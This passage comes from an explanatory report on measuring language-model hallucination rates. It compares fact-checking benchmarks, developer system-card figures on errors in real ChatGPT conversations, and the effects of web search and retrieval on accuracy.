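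Some of the decline occurs because obscure entities have shorter Wikipedia pages, which leave more true claims without support. Adding search results to the evidence shrank GPT-5's gap between the top and bottom bands from 24 to 13 points for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars, but mainly by lowering precision in the top band. The checker reads only five paragraphs per claim, so the search results probably displaced better evidence from the entity's own page.

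The researchers also compared the river lengths in the English responses with Wikidata, without using the checker. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the least popular, and Llama's was 84 km and 223 km. This supports the idea that popularity does affect accuracy, though Wikidata has errors of its own. For example, it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

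The drop from English to Chinese is harder to interpret. GPT-5's overall precision fell from 55% to 38% on rivers, from 66% to 40% on disasters and from 67% to 42% on cars. But on a Chinese translation of FActScore's data, the checker's precision estimate was 54%, lower than the 62% from human judges. Chinese Wikipedia also tends to have less evidence, so GPT-5's precision in Chinese may be higher than these figures suggest.

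Error rates in long responses vary widely with the topics and the checking method. According to *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5 models without web access have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a set of requests about mostly well-documented topics. On RiDiC, the checker found no support for 33–45% of GPT-5's claims in English.

### Errors in real conversations

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra replace PersonQA with ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measures how often a new model's response to the same conversation contains any factual error, and how often it repeats the reported one.

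OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported errors significantly less often. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the conversations users report are prone to errors, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

As with SimpleQA, this selection may make the test harder for the models whose errors it collects than for their successors. The test also misses errors that users did not notice.

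To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would make errors in ordinary use, OpenAI had it write a new final response for a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. Another model labelled problems such as fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. Concealed uncertainty was 10% less common than in the same simulation for GPT-5.5. Fabricated facts seem to have become more common, but OpenAI describes their rate as very low and the labels for this category as less precise. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5, so the method is better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often users see an error.

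An earlier OpenAI test used thousands of prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access. Aigazine reports these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong, but about one in 17 responses had a major error because each response contains many claims. Both rates are far below the error rates on SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions.

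Some of OpenAI's other figures are relative, which makes them harder to interpret. According to Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law. On conversations that users had reported, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. If these figures compare the number of such claims rather than their share of all claims, shorter responses could explain part of the improvement.

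A model can do badly on a test of short questions and still improve in conversation. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, measured only on the questions it failed to answer correctly. Yet the newsletter writer karozieminski notes that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5's individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, counting all claims. For a gain that large, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims could have been right, which suggests that OpenAI measured it on conversations prone to errors.

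Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview separates factual hallucinations from "input hallucinations", according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary. It also covers tests of whether the model resists false premises and pressure to change its answer. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, but such tests do not measure how often a model makes errors in real conversations.

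Outsiders can do little to check developers' figures. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain OpenAI's evaluations. Independent researchers can instead study public collections of conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found the highest hallucination rates, 60%, in conversations about mathematics and about dates and times. Many of those errors are probably calculation mistakes, and results on closed-book questions about stored facts would not predict them.

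### What web search changes

Search makes the largest difference on short questions whose answers are on the web. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, while GPT-4o Search Preview, which can search, answered 90% correctly, according to *HalluHard*. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95% correctly, and faulty questions may account for many of its errors.

The test suits search unusually well because its writers had to find a web page that supported each answer. A retrieved paragraph raised GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA by only 7 points. In Zhao and colleagues' 2024 study, search did little for long responses. Three of the four models with search got somewhat better strict scores when using it, but Sonar Large did better without it. Models with search generally wrote more and declined to answer less often, which gave them more chances for error. Some of their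 claims may also have come from pages that the checker did not have.

Systems that retrieve documents still make errors. In a field test of a Korean financial chatbot, human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses for various problems. They examined 434 of the flagged responses closely and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. *K-FinHallu* (2026) uses these figures to estimate a hallucination rate of about 22% across all responses. The estimate assumes that the examined responses were typical of those flagged. It is not comparable with a closed-book error rate, because it measures faithfulness to the retrieved documents.
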